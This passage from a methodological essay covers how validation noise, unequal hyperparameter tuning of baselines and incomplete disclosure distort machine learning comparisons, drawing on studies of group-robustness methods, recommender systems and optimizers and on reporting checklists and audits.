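Validation scores were consistently too high, and the model with the best validation score was sometimes not the best on the test set. One correction method, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut from the network's internal signals at a chosen layer. On one version of CelebA, validation accuracy was highest with the correction at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6.

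Follicles, a dataset of microscope images of ovarian tissue, has more minority examples. The selected P-ClArC model's accuracy there averaged 76.6% over the test groups, and changing one setting would have raised it to 81.1%. This comparison is weaker because the test set has only about 150 images and Delzer and Bender could identify the better model only from its test score.

The most striking sign of noise came from inaccurate group labels. Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments with labels from a tool that clusters images by the parts the network relied on. On a version of CelebA with watermarks as the shortcut, only 20% of the images the tool put in one minority group belonged there. Yet Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the validation groups that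 had only two images. This seems likely, although they ran no repeats that would separate selection noise from ordinary variation in training.

The study is less informative about the methods themselves. DFR normally retrains on fresh data, but the study reused training images, usually 32 of them, which the network had often already learned perfectly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but the study used it to repair an already trained one.

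One way to limit the effect of noise is to ignore differences that it could explain. Garg and colleagues do this in a method that sorts examples into easy and hard branches of a tree and uses those branches in place of group labels. They keep a deeper tree unless its worst-branch accuracy is lower than the best so far by more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is that best accuracy and *n* is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. At 80% accuracy and 100 examples, the tolerance is 7.8 points. This rule can't identify the better of two similar models, but it prevents chance results on a few examples from overriding a sensible default.

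### Are group labels for selection a reasonable thing to assume?

The argument for allowing group labels in the validation set is that a validation set is much smaller than a training set, so it needs fewer labels. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images whose backgrounds need labels, compared with 4,795 training images, and CelebA's validation set is about an eighth the size of its training set. The labels also improve worst-group accuracy a lot in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. Sometimes they already exist, for instance if a hospital records which scanner produced each image.

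The objection is that the labels defeat the purpose of a method like JTT. Labelling the groups requires knowing the shortcut, and people use these methods partly because they don't know it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, add that real data rarely divide into clean groups and that the available grouping often misses the real source of the problem. Delzer and Bender saw something like this when their tool sorted CelebA portraits by background colour instead of gender, and tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some of them. Validation labels for gender would not show whether a network relies on background colour.

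The disagreement is about whether the user knows the groups in advance. If she does, selecting models with group labels is realistic, but she could also use those labels to tune ERM, to discard images until the groups are equal in size, or to retrain the last layer. JTT then has to beat those baselines. If she doesn't know the groups, a JTT result selected with group labels is a kind of oracle result.

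The number of images to label also depends on how rare the worst group is. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. If the validation images came from the same mix, a researcher labelling them at random would need to label about 8,600 to find 100 waterbirds on land. She could barely tell the candidates apart with that many. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point at 80% accuracy would take 1,600 waterbirds on land, or about 137,000 labelled images.

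## When have competing methods been tuned fairly?

In many of the comparisons so far, one method had something its rivals lacked, such as an earlier stopping point or group labels for selection. A method can also have an advantage because more effort went into tuning it. Its inventor may adjust it for weeks, then run the baseline once with its default settings. Plain adversarial training caught up with TRADES when researchers stopped both early, and ERM matched its rivals in DomainBed when it got the same hyperparameter search. Similar results have appeared in other fields.

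### What happens when only one side is tuned

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared eight specialised methods, published between 2017 and 2021, with an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy. The task was image classification with very little training data, usually 50 images per class, on six datasets that included bird photographs, satellite images and medieval handwriting. For every method and dataset, they tried 100 or 250 configurations, using a search that stopped poor ones early. They picked the best configuration on a validation split, retrained it ten times and scored it on a separate test set.

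The baseline averaged 67.9% across the six datasets. Harmonic networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns, reached 68.7%, and no other specialised method got above 64.9%. Brigato and colleagues then looked up the baseline's accuracy in three of the original papers, which used similar data and the same architectures. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many percentage points each paper's own method changed by when Brigato and colleagues retuned it.

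| Paper's own method | Dataset | Baseline as published | Baseline after tuning | Change in the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks | CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 58.2 | about −0.5 |
| Harmonic networks | CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 58.2 | about −2 |
| Full convolution | ImageNet | 26.4 | 45.0 | about +5 |

Tuning added 6 to 19 points to the baselines and little or nothing to two of the three specialised methods, which suggests that the inventors of those two had already tuned them well. The published baselines probably used settings that suit large datasets. On the small CIFAR-10 subset, a common default (a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001) gave about 46% accuracy, and the best settings gave about 58%.

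The comparison with the published figures is approximate because each paper drew its own random subset of images. Brigato and colleagues chose the number of passes through the data in preliminary experiments with the baseline, which may have favoured it a little. They tested only the architecture of one rival method because they could not work out its original loss functions. The study is therefore good evidence that the published baselines were weak, and somewhat weaker evidence that the specialised methods don't help.

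A more extreme demonstration comes from recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. Shehzad and Jannach (2023, *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*) ran seven neural models on three datasets. They first picked arbitrary hyperparameters by hand from the usual ranges, then tuned every model with 10 to 50 trials. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant items near the top of the first ten suggestions.

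On each dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. On film ratings, for example, the best untuned model scored 0.071, while the tuned models scored between 0.100 and 0.300. Researchers could therefore have presented any of the seven models as the new state of the art by tuning only that one.

Using arbitrary settings exaggerates the effect of not tuning a baseline, because most researchers would at least start from published defaults. A careful researcher would also have noticed a problem, because recommending the most popular films to everybody, which involves no tuning, scored 0.162, more than twice the score of the best untuned model. A linear model called EASE, with one hyperparameter to tune, scored 0.343 and beat all seven neural models.

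Earlier evaluations of recommender systems support the same conclusion. Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, cites a series of reproductions in which most reported gains vanished once baselines were properly tuned. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) reports that comparisons run by people other than the inventors often find no clear winner across datasets.

Tuning results also depend on who does the tuning. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues asked 31 people to tune the same image network with the same data, graphics processor and random seeds. Each person could adjust 15 hyperparameters for up to 120 minutes and saw the validation accuracy after every run. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and scored it on 500 test images.

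People with more deep learning experience got better results (rank correlation 0.60) and needed fewer attempts. Even among those with more than nine months' experience, final accuracies differed by as much as 5 points. This was one small network and one dataset, and with 500 test images some of the gap could be chance, although everyone was tested on the same images. Still, everyone used the same method, and 5 points is more than the improvement many papers claim.

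### Equal in what?

Anand and colleagues advise researchers to put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into tuning their own method. Effort could mean the number of trials, the compute, how thoroughly the search covers each hyperparameter, the information used for selection, or the knowledge people bring to the search. Making one of these equal tends to make another unequal.

The number of trials is the easiest thing to check, but trials can differ greatly in computing time. In *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), training a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training a small neural network for the same task took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. Each method got fifty trials, so the network got about 25 times as much computing time.

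With equal computing time, logistic regression would have had about 1,250 trials to the network's fifty, and so many more chances of a lucky score. The result would also depend on how fast the code is, since a faster implementation of the same method gets more trials.

Another option is to try the same number of values for every hyperparameter. With five values each, EASE, which has one hyperparameter, needs five trials, while a method with four needs 5⁴, or 625. The methods then differ in both trials and compute, and an inventor could get a larger budget by adding hyperparameters that have no effect. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for training algorithms, instead requires the same computational budget for methods with different numbers of hyperparameters, so those with more get a sparser search.

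Equal information means the same validation data and the same labels. On Waterbirds, every method would get the 1,199 validation images with their group labels. Last-layer retraining (DFR) fits parameters on half of them, which leaves about 600 for choosing its settings, while ERM can use them all. The noise in DFR's selection scores is then about 1.4 times as large. A stricter researcher might also refuse any setting that earlier papers had tuned on the same benchmark. The baseline would then lose its published defaults, but she would still have her knowledge of her own method.

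Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to equalise. Some comparisons give every method the same search space, but this favours whichever method the ranges suit best. Shehzad and Jannach describe a paper that fixed the size of every model's internal representations at one value "for fair comparison", although the size should be tuned for each model.

Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make a comparison fair, and I think they are right if "fair" means equal in every respect. It is more useful to ask which claim the comparison has to support. Comparing what methods can achieve in expert hands requires a long search over good ranges for each one, but a reader who can run only ten trials needs to know which method does best after ten.

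### The expected best of *k* trials

Dodge and colleagues propose answering both questions by reporting a curve. For each number of trials *k*, it shows the validation score that the best of *k* random configurations would reach on average.

The curve takes no extra training, because the scores from a single random search are enough. Sort the *N* recorded scores from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*ₙ, with *n* = *N*. If we draw *k* of them at random, allowing repeats, the chance that none is above *v*ⱼ is (*j*/*N*)ᵏ. (Ties need no special treatment.) This gives

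expected best of *k* = sum over *j* of *v*ⱼ × [(*j*/*N*)ᵏ − ((*j*−1)/*N*)ᵏ]

Suppose five trials scored 70, 74, 76, 79 and 80. For *k* = 1, the formula gives their average, 75.8. For *k* = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 77.8.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials instead gives 78.3. The gap between the two estimates is small when *k* is much smaller than *N*, and largest at the right-hand end of the curve. Tang and colleagues also found that bootstrap confidence intervals around the original estimate were poor.

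Since the curve shows validation scores, it includes selection bias. Bajgar and colleagues give a version that largely avoids this bias by sorting the trials by validation score but using their test scores in the sum. The result estimates the test accuracy of the model a researcher would pick. Both versions assume independent trials, so they suit random search but not Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on earlier ones. They also can't predict what a longer search would find.

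Which method wins can depend on *k*, the number of tuning trials. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets up to about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. A comparison with five trials per method would therefore favor logistic regression, and one with fifty would favor the network, even though both give the methods equal budgets.

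Dodge and colleagues found the same when they measured the budget in time. They compared three ways of feeding words to a sentiment classifier: simple fixed word vectors, a pretrained language model called ELMo with frozen parameters, and ELMo with parameters adjusted to the task. The simple vectors were best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo from about six hours to a day, and adjusted ELMo at ten days. An earlier paper had recommended freezing ELMo, which was good advice for a one-day budget.

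### A hundred trials against five

The curves also show how large a lead unequal tuning can produce by itself. Suppose two methods are equally good, with *s* equal to 1 point and *e* equal to 0.5 points for both, as in the earlier example with 6,400 validation images. A researcher tries 100 configurations of her own method and five of the baseline, and reports the best validation score of each.

The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.508, and that of five is 1.163. Her method's expected lead is therefore

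(2.508 − 1.163) × √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 points

An untouched test set would remove only 0.3 points of this lead. The other 1.2 points are a real difference between these two networks, since the best of 100 configurations is usually better than the best of five. But that difference comes from her longer search and doesn't show that her method is better. At equal search budgets, the two methods perform identically.

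The table shows how the lead, in percentage points, shrinks as the baseline gets more trials. The new method always gets 100 trials.

| Trials for the baseline | Lead on the validation split | Lead on an untouched test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first few extra tuning trials for the baseline reduce the spurious lead the most. Going from one trial to ten removes more than half of it, while going from fifty to a hundred removes 0.3 points.

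If the two methods have the same distribution of scores, the new method will also have the higher validation score about 95% of the time. This is because the highest of all 105 scores is equally likely to come from any trial, and 100 of the trials are the new method's. The result holds even if the scores aren't normally distributed. Repeating the whole experiment with new seeds would therefore produce the same winner almost every time.

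If the researcher searched at random and kept her records, she can correct the comparison without any further training. She can calculate the expected best of five from her own 100 trials and compare that with the baseline's best of five. In this example, the expected lead falls to zero.

### Search spaces: the argument over optimizers

Researchers have argued about tuning most explicitly when comparing *optimizers*, the algorithms that change a network's parameters during training. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step. Adam also scales each parameter's step by how large its recent gradients (the slopes of the error) have been:

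step = learning rate × average gradient ÷ (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

Adam's ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and nearly everyone leaves it at 10⁻⁸. If ε is very large, however, it dominates the denominator, so every parameter gets the same scaling and Adam behaves like momentum. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that, with enough tuning, Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum. Likewise, momentum can't do worse than SGD.

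A well-known 2017 study found that Adam gave worse results than SGD on every task tried, with the learning rate and its schedule tuned but Adam's other settings left at their defaults. Choi and colleagues reran one of these experiments with the original code and got the same result. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all the optimizers reached nearly identical test error. They also reversed the ranking in a 2019 benchmark by tuning more hyperparameters. Across four of their tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. The best result on ImageNet, 77.1% validation accuracy, used a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475.

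"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" (Choi et al., 2019) concludes that the search space may be the most important single factor behind published optimizer rankings. The paper's own search spaces are open to the same criticism. Choi et al. chose the ranges for each optimizer and task after preliminary runs, sometimes two rounds, and acknowledge that they can't quantify the effort or the experience behind their first guesses. The final searches had 10 to 100 trials, but a newcomer with 100 trials would not have had those ranges.

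Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that an optimizer should count as an update rule together with a probability distribution for its hyperparameters, fixed across tasks. To calibrate these distributions automatically, they ran a wide random search for each optimizer on a range of tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result on a task, and fitted a distribution to them. They then compared the optimizers' expected best-of-*k* results on nine tasks.

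Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best at every budget. On the classification tasks, it did better on average than fully tuned Adam up to a budget of 16 trials. Variants of SGD trailed it by about 20% at small budgets and 10% at large ones. Fully tuned Adam kept improving and ended 2% to 3% behind.

Both studies found that tuning more hyperparameters becomes more worthwhile as the budget grows, but they disagree over whether the knowledge used to narrow a search space belongs to the optimizer or counts as tuning. The calibration by Teja S and colleagues doesn't fully avoid this problem, since it used most of the tasks on which they then tested, and they didn't count it toward the budget. Their range for ε also stopped at 1, far below the value that did best on ImageNet in the other study. Adam's usual defaults come from other people's tuning, which helps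 to explain why tuning one hyperparameter was enough.

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also compares optimizers for users who don't know in advance which hyperparameter values work on their problem. That comparison seems more relevant to most newcomers to a task, but a laboratory about to spend months on one model would learn more from Choi and colleagues.

### Rules that make the search space part of the entry

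The AlgoPerf benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), turns the second view into rules. It measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a set target on fixed hardware, across several tasks. Under one set of rules, entrants must supply one search space for all tasks, and the benchmark tries a fixed number of settings from it. Under the other, the algorithm must do any tuning itself, and the time this takes counts toward its result. A wide, careless search space therefore worsens the entrant's result, as it would a user's.

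The benchmark's baselines show how much the search space can matter. NadamW, a variant of Adam, was the fastest overall when the tuning included its momentum setting. With that setting fixed at the usual 0.9, it did about as well as AdamW (Adam with a modified weight decay). The way the researchers built the search spaces hurt two older momentum methods. Good settings for these methods differed so much between tasks that the ranges had to be wide, and many of the settings drawn from them were bad. It is hard to say whether the methods or the procedure is at fault.

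Even with rules for tuning, whether a comparison is fair depends on what the study holds equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole so that no direction dominates its update. They used two small language models and two small image networks, one of which trained on classes of very unequal size. They tried 23 candidate settings per task for each optimizer. They then trained models with the chosen settings on five seeds, starting both optimizers from the same initial parameters for each seed, and fixed every choice before looking at the test data.

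The table shows which optimizer had the lower validation loss, averaged over the training run, and by how much.

| Task | Equal training data | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 17.7 million parameters | Muon by 3.3% | AdamW by 7.0% |
| Language model, 33.6 million parameters | Muon by 4.5% | AdamW by 3.4% |
| Images, balanced classes | Muon by 17.0% | Muon by 19.7% |
| Images, unequal classes | Muon by 22.4% | Muon by 22.3% |

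Muon also had lower test loss in all 20 pairs of full-length runs. But it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, so it lost its lead on both language models when the two were compared at equal training time. That comparison may be somewhat unfair to Muon. When AdamW finished, Muon was presumably less than halfway through its run and its learning rate was still high. A schedule planned for the shorter time might have done better. Akhtar and colleagues warn that faster code or larger models could also change the order.

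They also measured how much each optimizer depends on tuning, by pretending that only some of the 23 candidates were available. With one candidate chosen at random, the average loss was 13.7% worse than the best in the pool for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With five candidates, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%. The gap between the optimizers at one candidate is larger than Muon's lead on the language models, so someone who can try only one candidate might do better with AdamW on those models. This is a rough guide, because the figures are averages over all four tasks. With five candidates, most of Muon's lead should remain.

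Giving each optimizer 23 candidates did not make the tuning fully equal. Muon has an extra learning rate for the parameters that are still trained with AdamW, so the 23 candidates covered its search space more thinly. Running 23 trials of Muon also takes as long as running roughly 49 to 68 trials of AdamW.

### Copying a baseline's published number

Researchers often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of tuning the baseline themselves. This saves compute and can seem more honest than rerunning a competing method badly, but the copied score depends on the original paper's data split, selection rule and tuning budget. For example, the worst-group accuracies reported for ERM on Waterbirds differ by more than 20 points between papers.

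A copied baseline accuracy can be too low if the baseline was poorly tuned, or too high if it was tuned on the test set. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, for example, a method with 55% accuracy could look like a large advance over a copied baseline of 46.5%, although the tuned baseline reaches 58.2%.

The tuning budget behind a published score is usually unknown. Dodge and colleagues estimated some of these budgets by calculating how many random tuning trials it would take, on average, to match the published score. For four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the estimates ranged from two trials for the simplest baseline to twenty for the original paper's proposed model. For a model that answers questions about a text, the estimate was about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. These estimates are rough because they depend on search ranges that Dodge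 and colleagues chose themselves. But with a generous budget, all four sentence models did substantially better than published, and the best model changed with the budget.

Rerunning a baseline with copied settings is better than copying its score, but the settings don't always carry over to another dataset. Four of the 21 recommender papers from 2022 that Shehzad and Jannach examined took their baselines' settings from public code defaults or the original papers. Brigato and colleagues found that the best weight decay for the same ordinary network ranged from 0.0004 on one dataset to 0.018 on another.

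### Tuning the baseline more than one's own method

An unequal tuning budget does not invalidate a comparison if the baseline gets the larger budget and the new method still wins. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a language model that earlier researchers had tuned with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. If a new model beats it with a smaller budget, it is sound to conclude that the new model is better, because more tuning would only be expected to help it. If the new model loses, it is unclear whether the model or its smaller budget is the cause.

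Tuning the baseline more than the new method therefore makes a claimed improvement more trustworthy, but it can hide a real one. In the worked example, suppose the new method is 1 point better but gets five trials against the baseline's 100. On average, it will appear half a point worse on the validation split and 0.2 points worse on an untouched test set.

The same caution applies to studies that set out to show that a field has made no progress. The researchers have some reason to tune the baseline with special care and to run other people's methods without further tuning. A null result is convincing only if each specialised method got a hyperparameter search at least as good as the baseline's.

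### A protocol

The following procedure assumes the researcher can do a few dozen training runs per method. It draws partly on Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*.

1. Write down the claim. "Best result that we could get with a long search" and "best result after 20 trials" call for different budgets. Choose the unit too, either trials or computing time.
2. Sort the hyperparameters into three groups: the difference under study, those to tune separately for each method, and those to fix for everyone. Google puts the learning rate and other optimizer settings in the second group almost always, because their best values tend to change with everything else. Fixing a setting limits the claim to that value.
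3. Give all methods the same data, architecture, pretrained parameters, validation labels and checkpoint rule, unless one of these is the difference under study.
4. Write a search space for each method, and make sure it contains the published default. Run a small pilot. If the best value lies near the edge of a range, widen the range and search again. Do this for the baseline as readily as for the new method, and count the pilot runs.
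5. Run the same number of random trials for each method and keep every score, including those of failed runs.
6. Draw the best-of-*k* curves. If they cross, the conclusion has to mention the budget.
7. Choose one configuration per method on the validation split, retrain it with several new seeds, and score it once on the untouched test set.
8. Compare the baseline with its best published result under the same conditions. If it falls short by more than the noise, find out why before claiming anything.

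The number of trials needed depends on the method. Schnabel tuned twelve recommender models on ten datasets and found that most reached 90% to 95% of their final gain within 40 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. The searches stopped at 50 rounds, so that final gain excludes anything a much longer search would have added. Bayesian optimisation improved fastest, random search ended up close behind, and a fixed grid did worst. Even a shared search algorithm may suit some models better than others. *Towards Fair and Rigorous Evaluations* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tuned six recommender models with seven search algorithms to match algorithms to models. Random search has the advantage of allowing the curves in step 6.

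### When equal tuning is unaffordable

A single training run of a large model can use up the whole budget, so the researcher can tune fewer hyperparameters. The results of Teja S and colleagues suggest that with only a handful of trials, it is better to tune the learning rate alone and leave the others at well-tested defaults. This works for established methods, but a new method has no tested defaults, so its inventor must either find some on other datasets or accept a disadvantage.

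A researcher can also try the same short list of settings for every method. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) built such lists from results on many small training problems. On larger models, working down the list found good settings faster than random search. In one case, settings from the list beat a well-established default after 67 runs, which is still a lot for a model that is slow to train. The list is neutral only between methods that share optimizer settings.

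Another option is to tune on short runs or smaller models. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, chose settings on runs a fifth as long as the final ones. Tuning this way is risky if the methods peak at different times, as defences against adversarial examples do.

If the new method has already had 100 trials and there is compute for only a few more runs, those runs should go to the baseline. In the worked example, where the baseline has had one trial, giving it five more removes nearly half of the spurious lead, while five more for the new method would add almost nothing to what is known about it. The researcher can then compare the methods at six trials each, using her records of the new method's 100 trials to estimate its expected best score in six. If she didn't keep those records, or searched by hand, she can claim only that her tuned method beat a lightly tuned baseline.

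## What do papers disclose about selection, and what should they state?

Readers can allow for selection bias, or for a baseline that got less tuning, if they know which data the researchers used to choose their models, how many candidates they compared, and whether the baselines went through the same search. Many papers leave out at least part of this, and in some cases readers can find it only in the code.

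### Disclosure in prose and in code

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. According to Fregonara and colleagues, its developers searched exhaustively over settings and kept "the model that performs best on the development set". On the smaller GLUE tasks, they also trained the model several times with different random elements and again kept the one that did best on that set.

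This shows which data was used to select the model, but the practice is test-tuning only if the reported score also comes from the development set. GLUE also has hidden test labels, so a paper can report both development and test scores, and the reader has to check each table's caption to see which it reports.

Fregonara and colleagues cite both the paper and the released code for RoBERTa, whose developers picked the checkpoint by validation accuracy. They cite only code for the official PyTorch example, which keeps the checkpoint that scores best on ImageNet's validation images. Researchers who train with that script also adopt its selection rule, and readers of a paper that mentioned only "the standard PyTorch recipe" would not know how the checkpoint was selected.

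The code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known methods for training image networks, labels ImageNet's validation images "test" in the messages it prints and in the names of the recorded scores. Someone who copied a number from such a log into a table could write "test accuracy" in good faith. Other researchers present their hyperparameter search on the validation images as an ablation, a comparison of variants meant to show what matters in a method. Readers then see the search but may not realise that it also selected the model behind the headline score.

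### What audits find

Reporting has been audited more systematically in applied fields. Between January 2016 and October 2021, three leading political science journals published 64 papers that used machine learning models with tunable hyperparameters. Only 13 reported both the final hyperparameter values and how they were tuned. Another 15 reported only the values, two reported only the tuning, and 34 reported neither. These counts cover the papers and their appendices but not the replication code, which reviewers usually don't consider.

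Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, looked at baselines separately. They searched 56 papers that used deep learning to predict or locate software faults, published at leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022, along with any linked code. The table shows how many papers provided each kind of information.

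| Information | For the proposed model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 41 of 56 | about 12 of 56 |
| Ranges searched | 14 of 56 | about 3 of 56 |
| Best values found | 4 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The baseline counts are approximate because Mukhtar and colleagues give percentages: 78% of papers had no information on baseline tuning and 94% had no search ranges. (Those percentages would also fit 28 and 34 of the 36 papers with accessible code, but the wording suggests that they refer to all 56.)

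Mukhtar and colleagues find it odd that anyone would spend days or weeks tuning baselines and not mention it. They suspect that some researchers tune their own model extensively and put less effort into the rest. I think that is likely, although leaving out tuning details is weak evidence that little tuning was done, because three quarters of the papers also omit the search ranges for their own model, which the researchers had every reason to tune. The difference between the two columns is stronger evidence than the low numbers.

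About a third of the 56 papers used a single split into training and test data, with no validation set. Mukhtar and colleagues point out that the researchers may therefore have tuned on the test set. The code seldom shows whether they did, since only five of the 36 accessible repositories included the code for tuning. Several papers described a grid search, but their repositories contained only one fixed set of values.

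A larger audit found that papers can omit more basic information too. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. They found no validation on held-out data in 24 papers and couldn't tell whether there was any in seven more. Only 19 papers linked to their code. The number of problems did not fall over the five years.

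The audit did not include tuning among its nine problems, so it doesn't show how many of the papers selected models on their test data. Two of the 27 questions in its separate reproducibility score concern hyperparameters, but a paper could fail both and still score well.

All three audits cover fields that apply machine learning. Papers at machine learning conferences may report more, partly because these conferences require authors to fill in a checklist.

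### What the rules ask for

NeurIPS (2026) rejects without review any submission that lacks its checklist. In the checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the authors specified all the training details, including the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them. Its guidelines also request code for the baselines as well as the new method. The closest the checklist comes to covering the number of candidates is an item on whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs.

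Authors may answer "no" with a justification, and doing so is generally not grounds for rejection. The NeurIPS (2022) list already included the question about training details.

The *Reproducibility Checklist* that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) used for its 2021 conference is more specific. For any result that involves a hyperparameter search, it requires the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds of each hyperparameter, the winning configuration and the criterion used to select it. Authors should also give the validation score for each test score, so readers can see how much the winning configuration's score drops on the test data. The checklist for ACL Rolling Review, the association's current review system, is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and also draws on the work of Dodge and colleagues.

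Researchers in other fields can use the 32-item checklist in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023). It is for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable people's life outcomes are, not for papers that propose new methods. It covers how the researchers selected and tuned the models they report, and whether the metric used for selection suits the task.

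The table compares the items as worded, without the longer guidance that comes with some of them.

| Information | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL, 2021 | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How authors chose the hyperparameters | Yes | Yes, with the criterion | Yes |
| Range searched for each one | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Number of runs | Not named, but asks about compute for unreported experiments | Yes | Not named |
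| Baselines | Code | Only as part of "all results" | Justification that they are appropriate |

None of these items covers whether the baselines got as much tuning as the new method. Run counts in the ACL format would reveal a comparison of a hundred trials with five, but only if authors listed them for each method. Under the REFORMS list, an untuned baseline could count as appropriate because it is a well-known method. A NeurIPS author could describe the search for the new method in detail, state that the baselines used default settings, and truthfully answer "yes" to the question about training details. The comparison would still be unfair, although readers could see why.

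REFORMS comes closest to covering earlier use of the test data, because it requires authors to justify that their preprocessing and modelling steps used only information from the training data. The NeurIPS checklist has no such item.

Checklists seem to change what authors provide. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them, and over 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. The gain may not last. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted public code for accepted papers at NeurIPS and four other leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share had been rising for several years, but it fell at all five conferences in 2025.

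### Automated checks and experiment logs

Conferences have also started to use AI agents to check papers. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, audited all 36 papers at STAI-X 2026 before publication. For each table or figure, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and any reason it might not be reproducible. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures against the code. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair, which affected ten papers, and an unresolved request would have kept a paper out of the proceedings. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, though some results were never fully reproduced.

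An audit like this tests whether the code produces the reported number. A network chosen on the test set would pass, because running the same code again gives the same inflated score. Repeating the search would reveal more, but a search over 30 configurations takes about 30 times as long as one run. Even without repeating any searches, 85 of the 133 checks did not succeed. The agent judged that 68 of those needed no action from the authors, since a check can fail for legitimate reasons, such as private data or very long run times.

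An agent could find some test-tuning by reading the code, without training anything. For example, it could notice that a script saves a new checkpoint whenever accuracy on the "test" images improves. This works only if a paper releases the code that did the selecting, which few of the fault-prediction papers did.

Other tools only compare statements with each other. Dong and colleagues describe the NeurIPS Checklist Assistant, a language model that compares authors' checklist answers with the manuscript without running code. In an adversarial test, rewriting the explanations for the answers made its evaluations more favourable, even though the manuscripts stayed the same.

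Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their experiment logs with the paper, and that reviewers check them. The bad practices they list include looking at test results to decide when to stop training, and picking the best checkpoint from several training attempts. If a log contained a test score for every pass through the data, reviewers could at least ask what the researchers used those scores for.

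The proposal covers the experiments behind a paper's claims, so authors could keep the logs of abandoned configurations private. They could also leave out the test curve. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that logs don't fully prevent data leakage. CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced optional log uploads in 2026, but mainly to track how much compute papers use.

### A statement that covers selection

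A useful disclosure can be short. Here is one for an invented comparison between a new method and ERM:

> We held out 5,000 training images as a validation split and used them to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints for both methods. We tried 40 random configurations of each method, with one seed each. For both, we drew the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01. Our method also has a penalty weight, which we drew from 0.1 to 100. In every run we kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. We retrained the best configuration of each method with five new seeds and scored it once on the test set. Before that, we had seen test scores for three early versions of our method and none for ERM. The appendix lists the chosen values and all 80 validation scores.

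A reader can use the run counts and scores to estimate the selection bias or draw the best-of-*k* curves. The search ranges and chosen values show whether ERM's best learning rate was at the edge of its range. The statement should also count pilot runs and any runs that an AI coding agent launched on its own.

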